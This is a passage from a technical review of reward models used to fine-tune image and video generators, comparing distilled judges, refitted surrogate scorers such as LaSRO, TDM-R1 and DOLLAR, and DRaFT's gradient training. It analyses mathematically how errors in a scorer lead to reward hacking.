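| 27B, GRPO | Yes | 86.0% | 98.3% | 0.72 |
| **27B teacher** | Yes | **89.6%** | **98.9%** | **0.76** |
| 9B, untuned | No | 65.6% | 75.0% | 0.34 |
| 9B, supervised | No | 74.6% | 84.0% | 0.53 |
| 9B, RewardDance | No | 78.2% | 89.7% | 0.52 |
| 9B, GRPO | Yes | 77.0% | 90.8% | 0.53 |
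| 9B, trained like the teacher | Yes | 84.0% | 96.0% | 0.63 |
| 9B, distilled reasoning | Yes | 83.1% | 96.4% | — |
| **9B student** | No | **88.6%** | **98.0%** | **0.74** |

The supervised models learned to output the human grades directly. The RewardDance models also learned from explanations that another VLM wrote afterwards. In the "distilled reasoning" version, the small model wrote its own reasoning and the teacher corrected it word by word.

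The student is only 0.9 percentage points less accurate than the teacher, and it outputs one token per criterion, while the 9B models that reason write about 750. It is almost five points more accurate than the 9B model trained like the teacher, so at this size, copying a larger model's grades worked better than reasoning.

The teacher and the student have similar accuracy but may still make different choices on many pairs. The teacher is wrong on 10.4% of the test pairs and the student on 11.4%, so they disagree on about 1% of pairs if the student repeats all the teacher's mistakes, and on almost 22% if they are never wrong on the same pair. Jin and colleagues do not report how often the two models agree.

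The student's 14-point lead over the supervised 9B model also has several possible causes. The student learned from full distributions instead of single grades, and its teacher was three times its size. The teacher could also grade images that had no human labels. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher's grade sometimes depended little on the reasoning it had just written. Distilling a 27B teacher that grades without reasoning would help isolate the benefit of reasoning, but their comparison doesn't include such a teacher.

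### Evidence that the explanations help

Two studies of image editing come closer to isolating this benefit. *Joint Reward Modeling* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) trained a scorer to rank edited images and reproduce GPT-5's explanations at the same time. In use, the scorer outputs only a score. On the image-editing part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, training on rankings alone gave 65.2% accuracy. Adding the explanations raised this to 69.3%, but assigning the same explanations to the wrong images lowered it to 59.2%. Using short descriptions of the images instead gave 67.1%. The scorer therefore benefited from the content of the explanations, and learning to evaluate the images helped more than learning to describe them.

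*CheckDistill* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) started its teacher and student from the same fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B. The teacher also received a checklist for the requested edit, a verdict on each item and a short rationale, all prepared by Gemini-3.0-Flash. The student learned to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities from the images and the editing instruction alone.

The student reached 72.3% on the same editing test, using about 10 output tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset gave 63.5% when the model scored images directly, and 67.7% when it first wrote its own checklist and verdicts, which took about 700 tokens. The gain over ordinary fine-tuning can't come from a larger teacher network, although another model supplied the evidence.

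Giving the teacher the reference scores as well lowered the student's accuracy to 70.1%. This may be because a teacher that has seen the reference score can copy it, so its probabilities contain less information about which other scores would be reasonable.

### Why 89% is not comparable with public tests

The four public preference scorers in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* reach 62% to 67% on ImageReward's test, and HPSv3 reaches 77% on its own test. Z-Reward reaches 88.6%, but on an internal test set with cleaner labels. Several annotators graded each test image, and Jin and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest grades before combining the rest. This removes much of the individual disagreement that limits accuracy on tests with one label per pair.

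A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. In ImageReward's data, a single label probably matches the majority choice about 78% of the time. If a scorer finds the majority choice on 89.6% of pairs and its errors are independent of the annotators', it will agree with only

$$0.896\times0.78+0.104\times0.22\approx72\%$$

of such labels. The same scorer could thus get 90% on one test and 72% on another, even if the images were equally difficult.

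The internal test also follows the training data's annotation guide, which favors models trained on those data. The results are useful for comparing the methods in the table, but the table includes no public scorer such as HPSv3. The untuned 27B model was already right on 95.4% of the clear pairs, so most of the improvement from training came on pairs whose grades differed by half a point or less.

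### Net preference after gradient training

Jin and colleagues then used the student's gradient to train a text-to-image generator that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. They used a version of ReFL that also trains earlier denoising steps and combined the student's scores on the four criteria into one reward. The student's output contains no sampled reasoning, so the gradient can pass from each mean grade through the image to the generator.

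Professional annotators compared images from the generator before and after this training, without knowing which was which, for 400 prompts. They called the new image better, about the same or worse. If $G$, $S$ and $B$ are the numbers of these verdicts, the net preference is

$$\frac{G-B}{G+S+B}.$$

The result was a net preference of 41.3%, which is the share of prompts where the new image was better minus the share where it was worse. Many combinations of verdicts could produce this figure. For example, the new image could be better for 60% of prompts, the same for 21.3% and worse for 18.7%. Without any ties, it would have to win about 70.7% of comparisons. *Diffusion-DRF*'s video generator had a net preference of 12% for following prompts.

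The 41.3% is good evidence that training on Z-Reward improved the images. It does not show how much of the improvement came from distilling a reasoning judge, because Jin and colleagues did not train the same generator on the supervised scorer or on HPSv3 for comparison.

The student's scores also rose on all four criteria over 10,000 training iterations. Scores for realism and aesthetics rose quickly at first, while those for prompt match and physical plausibility rose more gradually. But these are the student's own scores, which would also rise during reward hacking. In an example from *RationalRewards*, the generator Qwen-Image trained on scorers that output a single number, and its score kept rising while its images got worse.

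Accuracy on a fixed test set cannot rule this out. If the student overrates some unusual texture, the generator can learn to produce that texture even if it never appears in the test set. The final human comparison checks the result at only one point in training. Regrading images from several points in the run with the teacher could show when the student's scores start to go wrong.

### RoboAlign-R1 and a teacher that returns during training

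*ROBOALIGN-R1* (Wu, Li and colleagues, May 2026) uses the teacher in this way for a model that predicts videos of a robot arm carrying out an instruction. Its teacher is an eight-billion-parameter VLM fine-tuned on 10,000 annotated videos. It reasons in writing and then grades six criteria, including whether the robot completes the task and whether its contact with objects looks realistic, for a maximum total of 10 points.

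The student, which has 98 million parameters, learns to predict the teacher's six scores directly from eight frames and the instruction. It takes about 20 milliseconds per video, compared with about 2.8 seconds for the teacher. Wu and colleagues estimate that scoring 16 videos at each of 1,000 training steps takes 320 seconds with the student, compared with 12,000 to 45,000 seconds with the teacher.

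The student's scores correlate with the teacher's at 0.88, but a version that reads only the instruction reaches 0.52, probably because some tasks are harder to depict than others. During training, the student compares videos for the same instruction, so information about difficulty doesn't help. If the text-only version captures everything that the instruction can predict, the correlation for the rest of the score is about 0.83.

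The teacher's scores correlate with people's at 0.89 on 50 videos. With a sample this small, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.81 and 0.94. The student's scores correlate with the teacher's at 0.88, so if its errors are unrelated to the teacher's, its correlation with people would be about 0.88 × 0.89 ≈ 0.78.

At regular intervals during training, the teacher grades new videos from the current model, and Wu and colleagues update the student to match those grades. With these updates, the final video model averaged 8.52 out of 10, versus 8.09 with a fixed student. They trained the video model with GRPO, which uses only the values of the student's scores, so the result does not show whether the updates would also correct a reward gradient.

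The teacher gave both the 8.52 and the 8.09. These scores suggest that updating the student kept it closer to the teacher, but an error in the teacher's judgment could raise both. In a small blinded study, people preferred RoboAlign-R1's videos to those of iVideoGPT, the strongest competing model by the teacher's grades, in 66.7% of comparisons, and another 10% were ties. The study did not compare the versions with and without these updates.

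## LaSRO and TDM-R1, scorers refitted while the generator trains

A scorer trained once on a fixed set of judgments has to stay accurate on the images the generator produces later. Two methods instead query the target throughout training and repeatedly refit a surrogate to it, so the surrogate only has to be accurate on the generator's current images. Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024) introduced the first, LaSRO, in *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduced the second in *TDM-R1*. RoboAlign-R1 also updates its scorer during training, but it uses only the values of the scores, while LaSRO and TDM-R1 use the surrogate's gradient. The target needs no gradient, so it can be a program that counts objects or a VLM that answers questions.

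### Why one- and two-step generators resist policy gradients

Both methods are for fast generators, which developers distill from ordinary diffusion models so that they need only a few denoising steps. Policy-gradient training can also use targets without a gradient, but Jia and colleagues argue that it works poorly on generators with one or two steps, because these generators have little randomness, their last step is deterministic, and a small change in the input noise can change the image sharply.

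A common two-step sampler shows the first two problems. The generator $G_\theta$ predicts a clean latent from pure noise $x_T$, the sampler adds fresh noise $\epsilon$, and the generator predicts again:

$$\hat{x}=G_\theta(x_T,c),\qquad x_t=\alpha_t\hat{x}+\sigma_t\epsilon,\qquad x_0=G_\theta(x_t,c).$$

Policy-gradient training needs the probability of each random action, and the only one here is the choice of $x_t$. Its log-probability has the gradient

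$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_T,c)=\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\,\epsilon^{\top}\frac{\partial\hat{x}}{\partial\theta}.$$

The update multiplies this by the score of the final image. If the image scores well, training moves the first prediction towards the random noise the sampler added. The second prediction determines the finished image, but it contributes nothing to the update because it involves no random draw. A one-step generator therefore has no usable term. Adding noise after the last step would create one, but the noise would remain visible in the image.

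The third problem is that a two-step generator must make very large changes at each step. A 50-step sampler alters the image gradually, so a slightly different action usually produces a slightly different result. When one step has to turn noise into a nearly complete picture, a small change in its input can change the picture a lot. The score of one sample is then a poor predictor of the scores of similar samples, and the policy gradient becomes very noisy. A differentiable surrogate avoids this guesswork because its gradient gives a direction of improvement for every entry of the latent.

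Luo and colleagues also note that many methods for training diffusion models on score values in effect weight the usual denoising loss. That loss favors blurry averages, which a few-step generator has little chance to sharpen later. When they added such a loss while training a four-step generator, its images became blurry and its performance eventually declined.

Better adaptations can reduce these problems. *FewStepRL* traces part of the trouble to a mismatch in what the network predicts. An ordinary diffusion model predicts the direction of change at one noise level, while many few-step models predict the average direction over a long interval. Three methods that use score values got better GenEval2 results with a correction for this difference than with the original formula. A surrogate is therefore no longer the only way to train a few-step generator on a target that has no gradient.

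### How LaSRO trains and refits its scorer

LaSRO's surrogate works directly on the latents of Stable Diffusion XL. For a 1024 × 1024 image, the latent has 65,536 values, compared with about 3.1 million in the decoded image. Jia and colleagues build the surrogate from a pretrained diffusion model, which can already process these latents and relate them to a prompt.

The first of their two algorithms trains the surrogate before the generator changes:

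1. Generate latents for a prompt and decode them into images.
2. Ask the target which of two images is better. If it returns scores, compare the scores.
3. Train the surrogate with the Bradley–Terry loss to give the better image's latent the higher score.

The target can be any procedure that ranks images, because only its rankings reach the surrogate.

The second algorithm alternates between updating the generator and updating the surrogate. To update the generator, it scores a generated latent with the surrogate and backpropagates the gradient into the generator's weights, keeping the surrogate fixed. The gradient never passes through the decoder or the target. To update the surrogate, it keeps the generator fixed, ranks newly generated images with the target, and trains the surrogate on the new pairs.

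Suppose the surrogate mistakenly gives strongly saturated images high scores. The generator starts to produce them, and some come out more saturated than others. If the target ranks the less saturated ones higher, the next refit lowers the surrogate's scores for strong saturation. A fixed surrogate would keep scoring those images too high.

This correction depends on variation among the new images. If every image is equally saturated, the surrogate can't learn from any pair that less saturation would be better. Comparing new images with older or real ones would help, as would training the surrogate on the target's actual scores. LaSRO can use a wider range of images than a basic policy-gradient method, because the surrogate can learn from any ranked latents, including those the current generator would rarely produce.

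### LaSRO's results and the comparison with ImageReward's own gradient

With ImageReward as the target, LaSRO raised the mean score of a two-step generator from 0.781 to 0.998. Jia and colleagues also tested Black and colleagues' policy-gradient method and Diffusion-DPO, which trains a generator directly on preference pairs, and both reached about 0.83.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.4, one point of ImageReward score corresponded to an increase of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 in the log-odds of winning a human comparison. At that rate, LaSRO's gain of 0.217 would correspond to winning about 54% of comparisons with the original generator. The rate may differ for LaSRO's generator, and the 0.998 is the score that training optimized, so it cannot show whether people liked the images more. Jia and colleagues chose checkpoints using FID, which compares the overall statistics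 of generated and real images. This gives some protection against a generator that drifts far from realistic images, but FID does not measure preference or check individual prompts.

LaSRO also improved results on two targets that provide no gradient. One is based on answers to questions about whether objects have the attributes named in the prompt, and the other measures how well a caption of the generated image matches the prompt. These experiments are closer to the method's purpose than those with ImageReward, which developers could backpropagate through directly. But here too, a higher score means that the generator satisfied the automated check more often, and an error in the questions or captions would affect both training and evaluation.

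Jia and colleagues got worse results when they used other backbones for the surrogate or did not refit it during training. Training on the surrogate's gradient raised the ImageReward score more than training on ImageReward's own gradient. They present all three comparisons as curves, without exact figures.

That last result is surprising because the surrogate only approximates ImageReward. ImageReward's gradient is, by definition, the direction in which its score rises fastest for a tiny change to the image. But training takes steps of finite size, and the steepest direction at one point may be a poor guide even a short distance away. Consider the function

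$$f(x)=x+0.1\sin(100x).$$

The function $x+0.1\sin(100x)$ rises by about 1 over a distance of 1, but its slope, $1+10\cos(100x)$, swings between −9 and 11. A straight line fitted to widely spaced points would have a slope close to 1 and would better predict the change over a step of moderate size. A surrogate trained on pairs of clearly different images may similarly smooth out ImageReward's small-scale fluctuations.

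Other explanations are possible. ImageReward's gradient passes through image resizing and the decoder, while the surrogate takes the latent as input directly. The diffusion backbone may also be better at recognizing defects in partly formed images, and the training settings may suit the surrogate better. The tests with other backbones and without refitting show that the backbone and refitting both matter, but they do not measure whether the surrogate's gradient is smoother. Jia and colleagues could test this by changing an image along each gradient by increasing amounts and recording ImageReward's score each time.

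The advantage may not carry over to other generators. *FewStepRL* found that methods using the target's gradient were the most effective when that gradient was available and practical to compute, and that ReFL alone was a strong baseline. The comparison did not include LaSRO.

### The surrogate as a value function

Jia and colleagues relate LaSRO to value-based reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to predict the reward that will follow from an action. For a one-step generator, the prompt is the situation and the finished latent is the action. A surrogate $Q_\phi(c,z)$ that predicts the target's score is then a value function, and its gradient trains the generator:

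$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Q_\phi(c,z)}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial G_\theta(x_T,c)}{\partial\theta}\right],\qquad z=G_\theta(x_T,c).$$

Actor–critic algorithms have this structure. A critic estimates the value of the actor's actions, and the actor changes its actions to raise that estimate. The actor tends to find actions that the critic overrates, so the critic has to keep learning from new actions and their actual rewards. LaSRO refits its surrogate for the same reason.

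When the generator takes more than one step, a value function can also assess an unfinished image. The image's value is the average score of the finished images the generator could produce from it. An ordinary scorer such as ImageReward is trained only on finished images, which is why ReFL uses it only late in denoising.

Diffusion models are well suited to scoring unfinished images because they are pretrained at every noise level. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, use one to compare noisy latents without converting them to pixels. *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (2025) extends the idea to video, where the early steps establish much of the scene and its motion. Its scorer is built from a video generator and can supply gradients to ReFL at those steps.

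*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) shows how to limit the number of queries to an expensive target scorer. Its algorithm first trains a surrogate on a batch of generated images that the target has scored. In each later round, it updates the generator many times using only the surrogate, which scores a prediction of the finished image. The target then scores new images, and the algorithm retrains the surrogate on these and all the earlier ones. The developer sets the number of queries for each round in advance, so more generator updates do not necessarily require more judgments. But making more updates between queries increases the risk that the generator will exploit the surrogate's errors.

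### TDM-R1's score from two diffusion models

*TDM-R1* gets its surrogate from the difference between two diffusion models. One is a trainable model $p_\phi$ and the other a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$. The method takes a latent $x_{t_k}$ from step $k$ of the generator, adds noise to it in stages, and compares how probable the two models make the path back. The score is

$$\tilde{r}_\phi(x_{t_k},c)\approx\beta\,\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{p_\phi(x_{t_k:T}\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t_k:T}\mid c)}\right]+\beta\log Z(c).$$

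Here $x_{t_k:T}$ is the whole sequence from that latent to pure noise, $\mathbb{E}_q$ averages over the added noise, $\beta$ sets the scale, and $Z(c)$ is a constant that depends only on the prompt. A latent gets a high score if the trained model assigns it a much higher likelihood than the reference model does.

Diffusion models don't readily give the probability of a whole image, but each denoising step has a simple normal distribution. If both models use the same variance $\eta_t^2$ and predict means $\mu_\phi$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, one step contributes

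$$\log\frac{p_\phi(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}=\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2-\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\phi\rVert^2}{2\eta_t^2}.$$

The score rises when the trained model predicts the less noisy latent more accurately than the reference does. Training the surrogate therefore makes $p_\phi$ better at reconstructing good images and worse at reconstructing bad ones, relative to the reference.

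For each prompt, the generator makes 24 images and the target scores them. Luo and colleagues subtract the group's mean score from each score $r_i$ and divide by the standard deviation to get an advantage $A_i$. Images with positive advantages form the better group $\mathcal{G}^+$ and the rest form the worse group $\mathcal{G}^-$. Each group's total is a weighted sum of the surrogate's scores, and a Bradley–Terry loss compares the totals:

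$$R(\mathcal{G})=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{G}}|A_i|\,\tilde{r}_\phi(x_i,c),\qquad -\log\sigma\big(R(\mathcal{G}^+)-R(\mathcal{G}^-)\big).$$

Suppose a counting program accepts 6 of the 24 images, scoring them 1 and the others 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted image gets a weight of 1.73 and each rejected one 0.58. Each group's weights add up to about 10.4, so any constant added to every score, including $\beta\log Z(c)$, cancels out, and the method never has to compute it.

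If all 24 images in a group receive the same score, the surrogate has no differences to learn from. With a pass-or-fail target and a 92% chance of success on every image, this would happen in about 14% of groups. A target that gives partial credit would provide more information near the end of training.

Luo and colleagues want to train every step of the generator. Their generator follows a deterministic path after the initial noise, so each unfinished latent leads to exactly one finished image and can be given that image's score. If the path were random, the same latent could lead to both good and bad images, and one image's score would be a noisy estimate of the latent's value. In their experiments, the deterministic version learned faster and reached a better result.

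In each iteration, the method generates and scores a group of images, updates the surrogate, and updates the generator to raise the surrogate's score. A second term in the generator's loss keeps its distribution of images close to the pretrained model's. The reference model changes slowly, following a moving average of the surrogate's weights. Luo and colleagues found that a fixed reference made training less stable.

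### GenEval from 61% to 92% in four steps

Luo and colleagues first trained a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using GenEval's automatic checks as the target. Accuracy on GenEval rose from 61% to 92%, compared with 63% for the original model using 80 network evaluations. Object placement improved most, from 23% to 93%. Counting rose from 49% to 88%, and assigning attributes to the right objects from 44% to 91%.

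A second run targeted the accuracy of text in the image, measured by a program that reads the text. The table also includes five learned measures that neither run optimized. DeQA measures visual defects, and UnifiedReward is a VLM-based scorer.

| Measure | Four-step generator | After GenEval training | After text training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GenEval | 0.61 | **0.92** | 0.67 |
| Text accuracy | 0.55 | 0.59 | **0.95** |
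| LAION aesthetic score | 5.41 | 5.42 | 5.45 |
| DeQA | 4.05 | 4.07 | 4.11 |
| ImageReward | 0.99 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| PickScore | 22.36 | 22.39 | 22.62 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.30 | 3.55 | 3.51 |

The bold figures are the optimized scores. The other measures held steady or rose, which makes it less likely that the generator only learned to exploit flaws in one scoring program. Each run also somewhat improved the score that the other run optimized. For comparison, the policy-gradient method Flow-GRPO reached 95% on GenEval with the 80-evaluation model, but the aesthetic score fell from 5.39 to 5.25.

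These checks are automated, and Luo and colleagues report no human ratings. ImageReward, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor can make the same errors, and none of the measures in the table tests whether the generator still produces varied images for the same prompt.

To test whether refitting helps, Luo and colleagues compared their surrogate with a frozen one from a diffusion model that had already undergone reward training. On text rendering, the generator improved faster and reached a better final result with the refitted surrogate. They suggest that the frozen one had learned from images unlike those of the four-step generator and could not adjust to the generator's current weaknesses. The two surrogates also had different training histories, so refitting may not explain the whole gap. Freezing *TDM-R1*'s own surrogate partway through a run would be a cleaner test.

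The surrogate's diffusion model can also generate images. After the GenEval run, it reached 89% with 80 evaluations, less than the four-step generator it had helped to train. The generator can do better because the surrogate only has to provide a useful direction of improvement, which the target keeps correcting.

*TDM-R1* also works with learned scorers as targets, using their values but not their gradients. With HPSv3 as the target, it trained a four-step version of the six-billion-parameter generator Z-Image to a mean HPSv3 score of 9.90, compared with 9.13 for the fast version Z-Image-Turbo and 7.32 for the original model. The four-step version also scored highest on GenEval, at 77% compared with 73% and 66%. But Luo and colleagues did not train the same generator on HPSv3's gradient, so these results do not show whether the surrogate was worth using when the target was differentiable.

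### DOLLAR's small scorer for video

A surrogate can also help when the target is differentiable but computing its gradient takes too much memory. Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *DOLLAR* with a four-step generator of 128-frame videos. They estimate that backpropagating HPSv2 or PickScore through all the frames, even at 192 × 320, would take more than 90 GB, not counting the decoder, and their GPUs had 80 GB.

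Their solution is a latent scorer with about 763,000 parameters, compared with 632 million for HPSv2. Its backward pass takes about 26 MB. The small scorer $s_\phi$ learns to match the large scorer's value $R$ for the decoded video by minimizing

$$\big(R(D(z),c)-s_\phi(z,c)\big)^2.$$

Unlike LaSRO's ranking loss, this also trains the surrogate to match the size of the differences between scores. Ding and colleagues train the surrogate on real videos and the generator's current output, updating it alongside the generator. The large scorer still has to evaluate the decoded video, but only in a forward pass, which takes about 6 GB of memory.

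The published description does not make clear how the small scorer uses the video. The scorer averages the text features into one vector, then applies attention over the text using the image features as queries. Because there is only one text vector, its attention weight is always 1. Unless the code contains another path from the image features to the output, such as adding them back after the attention layer, the score would depend only on the text and have no gradient with respect to the video.

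With HPSv2 as the target, people preferred the surrogate-trained generator to one trained with a policy gradient in 57.3% of comparisons, excluding ties. They preferred the final *DOLLAR* model, which was trained with an additional distillation loss, to the 50-step teacher in 51.1% of comparisons and to the commercial generator Gen-3 in 45.6%. The model was about as good as the teacher overall, and its denoising took less than a fifteenth as long.

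With PickScore as the target, the final model scored 82.37 on the automated benchmark VBench, compared with 80.25 for its teacher. But people preferred the teacher overall, as well as for motion and fit to the prompt. Ding and colleagues suggest that VBench responds strongly to color and lighting but often misses distorted shapes and unnatural movement. PickScore and HPSv2 both score individual frames, so neither can directly detect bad motion, and a surrogate that matched them perfectly would have the same weakness.

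Ding and colleagues did not compare the surrogate with a direct gradient, because they lacked the memory to run that baseline. They estimate that backpropagating through HPSv2 would take 12.4 GB for 12 frames and 48.4 GB for 64 frames, again without the decoder. A comparison that trained on a subset of frames might therefore have been feasible.

### The cost of asking the target again

Refitting suits targets that can score images quickly and often. A program that counts objects can score every new batch, and so can a VLM if the developer has enough compute. Human judgments are much harder to collect at this pace. Even with one group of 24 images per update, 1,000 updates of *TDM-R1* would require 24,000 judgments. At ten seconds each, these would take one person about 67 hours, and training would have to wait for each batch. Collecting judgments only every few hundred updates would be more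 practical, provided the surrogate stayed reliable in between.

Replacing people with ImageReward or HPSv3 removes the delay, but refitting then keeps the surrogate close to that scorer's judgment rather than people's. If the scorer prefers oversaturated images, its new labels will favor them too. The surrogate may even make reward hacking more effective by giving the generator an accurate, up-to-date guide to the scorer's mistakes.

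*DOLLAR* reports training a video generator on a surrogate for dynamic degree, a metric that measures the amount of motion. The generator's score rose to 0.97, compared with an average of 0.75 in the training videos, partly because it filled its videos with flowing noise, which lowered their quality. Ding and colleagues sometimes saw such over-optimization within a few hundred iterations. Refitting the surrogate more often would not have prevented it, since the metric itself counted the noise as motion.

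## DRaFT and how scorer error reaches the generator through gradients

LaSRO and TDM-R1 correct their surrogates throughout training, but most gradient training uses a fixed scorer. A mistake in that scorer's gradient can push the generator the same way at every update. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 this way with their method, Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), and saw both benefits and damage.

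### Backpropagating through fifty steps or one

In its full form, DRaFT generates an image in 50 denoising steps, scores it and backpropagates the score through all 50. To save memory, it stores only the latent that enters each step and recomputes the other intermediate values during the backward pass. It trains only small added matrices (LoRA).

Clark and colleagues also developed two cheaper versions:

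- *DRaFT-K* generates the image in the same way but backpropagates only through the last K steps, treating the latent that enters them as a constant.
- *DRaFT-LV* backpropagates through the last step only, then gets further gradients from the same image. It adds a little noise to the finished latent, removes it with one more run of the denoiser and scores the result. Doing this twice per image adds about 10% to the computation and makes training about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1.

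DRaFT-1 resembles ReFL, except that it always scores the finished image. The table gives average HPSv2 scores, multiplied by 100, for generators trained on HPSv2 unless stated otherwise.

| Generator | HPSv2 score |
|---|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, before training | 26.95 |
| DRaFT-50 | 30.33 |
| DRaFT-30 | 31.16 |
| DRaFT-10 | 34.31 |
| DRaFT-5 | 35.00 |
| DRaFT-1 | 34.67 |
| DRaFT-LV | 35.36 |
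| ReFL | 34.27 |
| DRaFT-1, trained on PickScore | 28.75 |

Backpropagating through fewer steps mostly gave higher scores. Clark and colleagues found that the gradients grow explosively as the number of steps increases, and that beyond 30 steps they are almost perpendicular to DRaFT-1's gradient. Limiting the gradient's size helped DRaFT-50, but it still scored lower. As with ReFL, training through late steps also affects the early ones. When they switched the LoRA matrices on only for the end of sampling, the matrices had to be on for at least the last 10 to 20 steps to change the images substantially.

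### High scores and near-identical images

DRaFT-LV's gain of 8.4 points is almost twice the gap between GLIDE (23.55) and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (27.86), the weakest and strongest generators in the comparison. A few hours of fine-tuning are unlikely to have improved an old generator that much as judged by people. Clark and colleagues describe the generators trained on HPSv2 or PickScore alone as overfit, with less variety and photorealism.

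The run trained on PickScore supports this. It raised the HPSv2 score by 1.8 points, less than a quarter of the 7.7-point gain from training on HPSv2 with the same method. Even this smaller gain may come partly from errors that the two scorers share, since they have the same backbone.

The collapse was easiest to see with the LAION aesthetic predictor. Clark and colleagues trained on 45 prompts, each naming a common animal. The images improved at first, but every gradient method eventually produced very similar high-scoring pictures.

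A longer run on a weighted mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score had clearer benefits. Given the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", the trained generator almost always drew the scene described, while the original did so less than half the time. But the trained generator also added detail when the prompt was for a simple drawing.

### A small error can have a steep slope

For a fixed prompt, write the score of an image $y$ as

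$$r(y)=v(y)+e(y),$$

where $v$ is the image's true value to people and $e$ is the scorer's error. Gradient training moves the image by a small step $\eta\,(\nabla v+\nabla e)$. To first order, the two parts change by

$$\Delta v\approx\eta\big(\lVert\nabla v\rVert^2+\nabla v\cdot\nabla e\big),\qquad \Delta e\approx\eta\big(\lVert\nabla e\rVert^2+\nabla v\cdot\nabla e\big).$$

The squared true gradient always increases the image's value. The product of the true gradient and the error gradient can add to this gain or cancel it. The value can fall only if the error gradient is longer than the true gradient and points partly against it.

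An image has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and two unrelated directions in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular. If the true gradient and the error gradient are unrelated, their dot product is therefore close to zero, and each gradient raises only its own part of the score. If the error gradient is three times as long as the true one, the error rises nine times as much as the true value, so only a tenth of the rise in the score comes from the true value.

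Larger steps can do actual harm. Suppose the true slope is 1, the error slope is 3 in a perpendicular direction, and moving a distance $d$ in that direction lowers the value by $d^2/2$. After a step of size $\eta$, the changes are

$$\Delta v=\eta-4.5\,\eta^2,\qquad \Delta r=10\,\eta-4.5\,\eta^2.$$

The image's value peaks at $\eta\approx0.11$ and falls below its starting value after 0.22. The score keeps rising until 1.11, ten times the best stopping point. This simple example follows the usual course of reward hacking, in which images improve at first and then get worse while their scores keep rising.

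A scorer's gradient can be far off even if its values are almost exact. Suppose the true value is $x$ and the scorer's error is $0.01\sin(1000x)$. The error never exceeds 0.01, but its slope is $10\cos(1000x)$, which ranges from −10 to 10. This scorer correctly ranks any two points more than 0.02 apart, so it could get 100% on a preference accuracy test. Yet its gradient has the wrong sign at 47% of points, and gradient ascent with very small steps stops at the top of the nearest ripple, less than 0.007 away.

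Small slopes in the scorer's error can also add up across an image. ImageReward reads 224 × 224 color images, which have 150,528 values between 0 and 1. If the error had a slope of only 0.001 in each value, shifting every value by one brightness level out of 255, which people would hardly notice, could raise the score by about 0.6. That is more than half a standard deviation of ImageReward's scores.

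Research on optimizing other expensive functions supports this emphasis on slopes. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) cites a proof that the performance of gradient-based search is bounded by the gap between the surrogate's gradient and the target function's. It argues for training surrogates to match gradients instead of values.

Clark and colleagues have indirect evidence that a scorer's gradient can change over short distances. They tried to reduce DRaFT-LV's computation by computing the scorer's gradient once, at the finished image, and reusing it for the slightly different copies. Training became unstable and the model did not learn effectively, possibly because the copies had different gradients. But reusing gradients may not always fail, since Lee and colleagues made several methods more efficient by using gradients from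 clean images to train noisier steps.

### Which errors the generator can reproduce

Gradient training changes the generator's weights $\theta$, so it can reach only those images that a change in the weights can produce. Let $J=\partial y/\partial\theta$ be the generator's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each weight affects each pixel. A gradient step on the weights changes the true value by

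$$\Delta v\approx\eta\big(\lVert J^\top\nabla v\rVert^2+(J^\top\nabla v)\cdot(J^\top\nabla e)\big).$$

If no small change in the weights produces a pattern of pixel noise, $J^\top$ maps that pattern to zero, so a scorer that overrates it does no harm in this step. Errors in how a scorer judges colors, textures and lighting can do much more harm, because a generator can easily change them.

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) used this filtering effect years before DRaFT to find images that strongly activate a given neuron. Unconstrained searches had often found "fooling" images that activated the neuron but did not resemble what it had learned to detect. Restricting the search to images that a generator could produce kept the results closer to natural images.

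However, a generator does not filter out every scorer error. *Paint by Word* (2021) optimized the output of a generator trained on bird photographs to match "A photo of a yellow bird flying through the air" according to CLIP. The CLIP score kept improving while the image looked less and less like a flying bird. The paper switched to a gradient-free search method to avoid such results.

Clark and colleagues showed that training a diffusion model can exploit a classifier in the same way. They trained Stable Diffusion on prompts such as "mouse" to make images that an image classifier would label as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but took on cat-like textures, which were enough to change the label.

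Training on many prompts also filters out some of the scorer's errors. Each update averages the gradients from a batch of images, so errors that vary from image to image tend to cancel. Errors shared across images, such as a preference for saturated colors, accumulate instead. This may be why overtrained generators often develop one recognizable style.

Adjusting the starting noise for a single image lacks this averaging. *MIRA* (2025) reports that this optimization often produces unnatural images with high contrast and saturation. Keeping the noise close to its starting point is not enough to prevent these results, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a substantially different image.

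Which denoising steps are trained also matters, since late steps mainly control fine detail. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) compared training on different parts of the denoising process, using human judgments of images for 200 prompts. Leaving out the early steps made the images less realistic and more prone to oversaturation and artifacts. Training on all steps still led to considerable reward hacking, which the researchers attribute to the late steps. DRaFT-1's high scores may thus come partly from training at the step where color and texture errors are easiest to exploit.

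### Best-of-n selection has a limit

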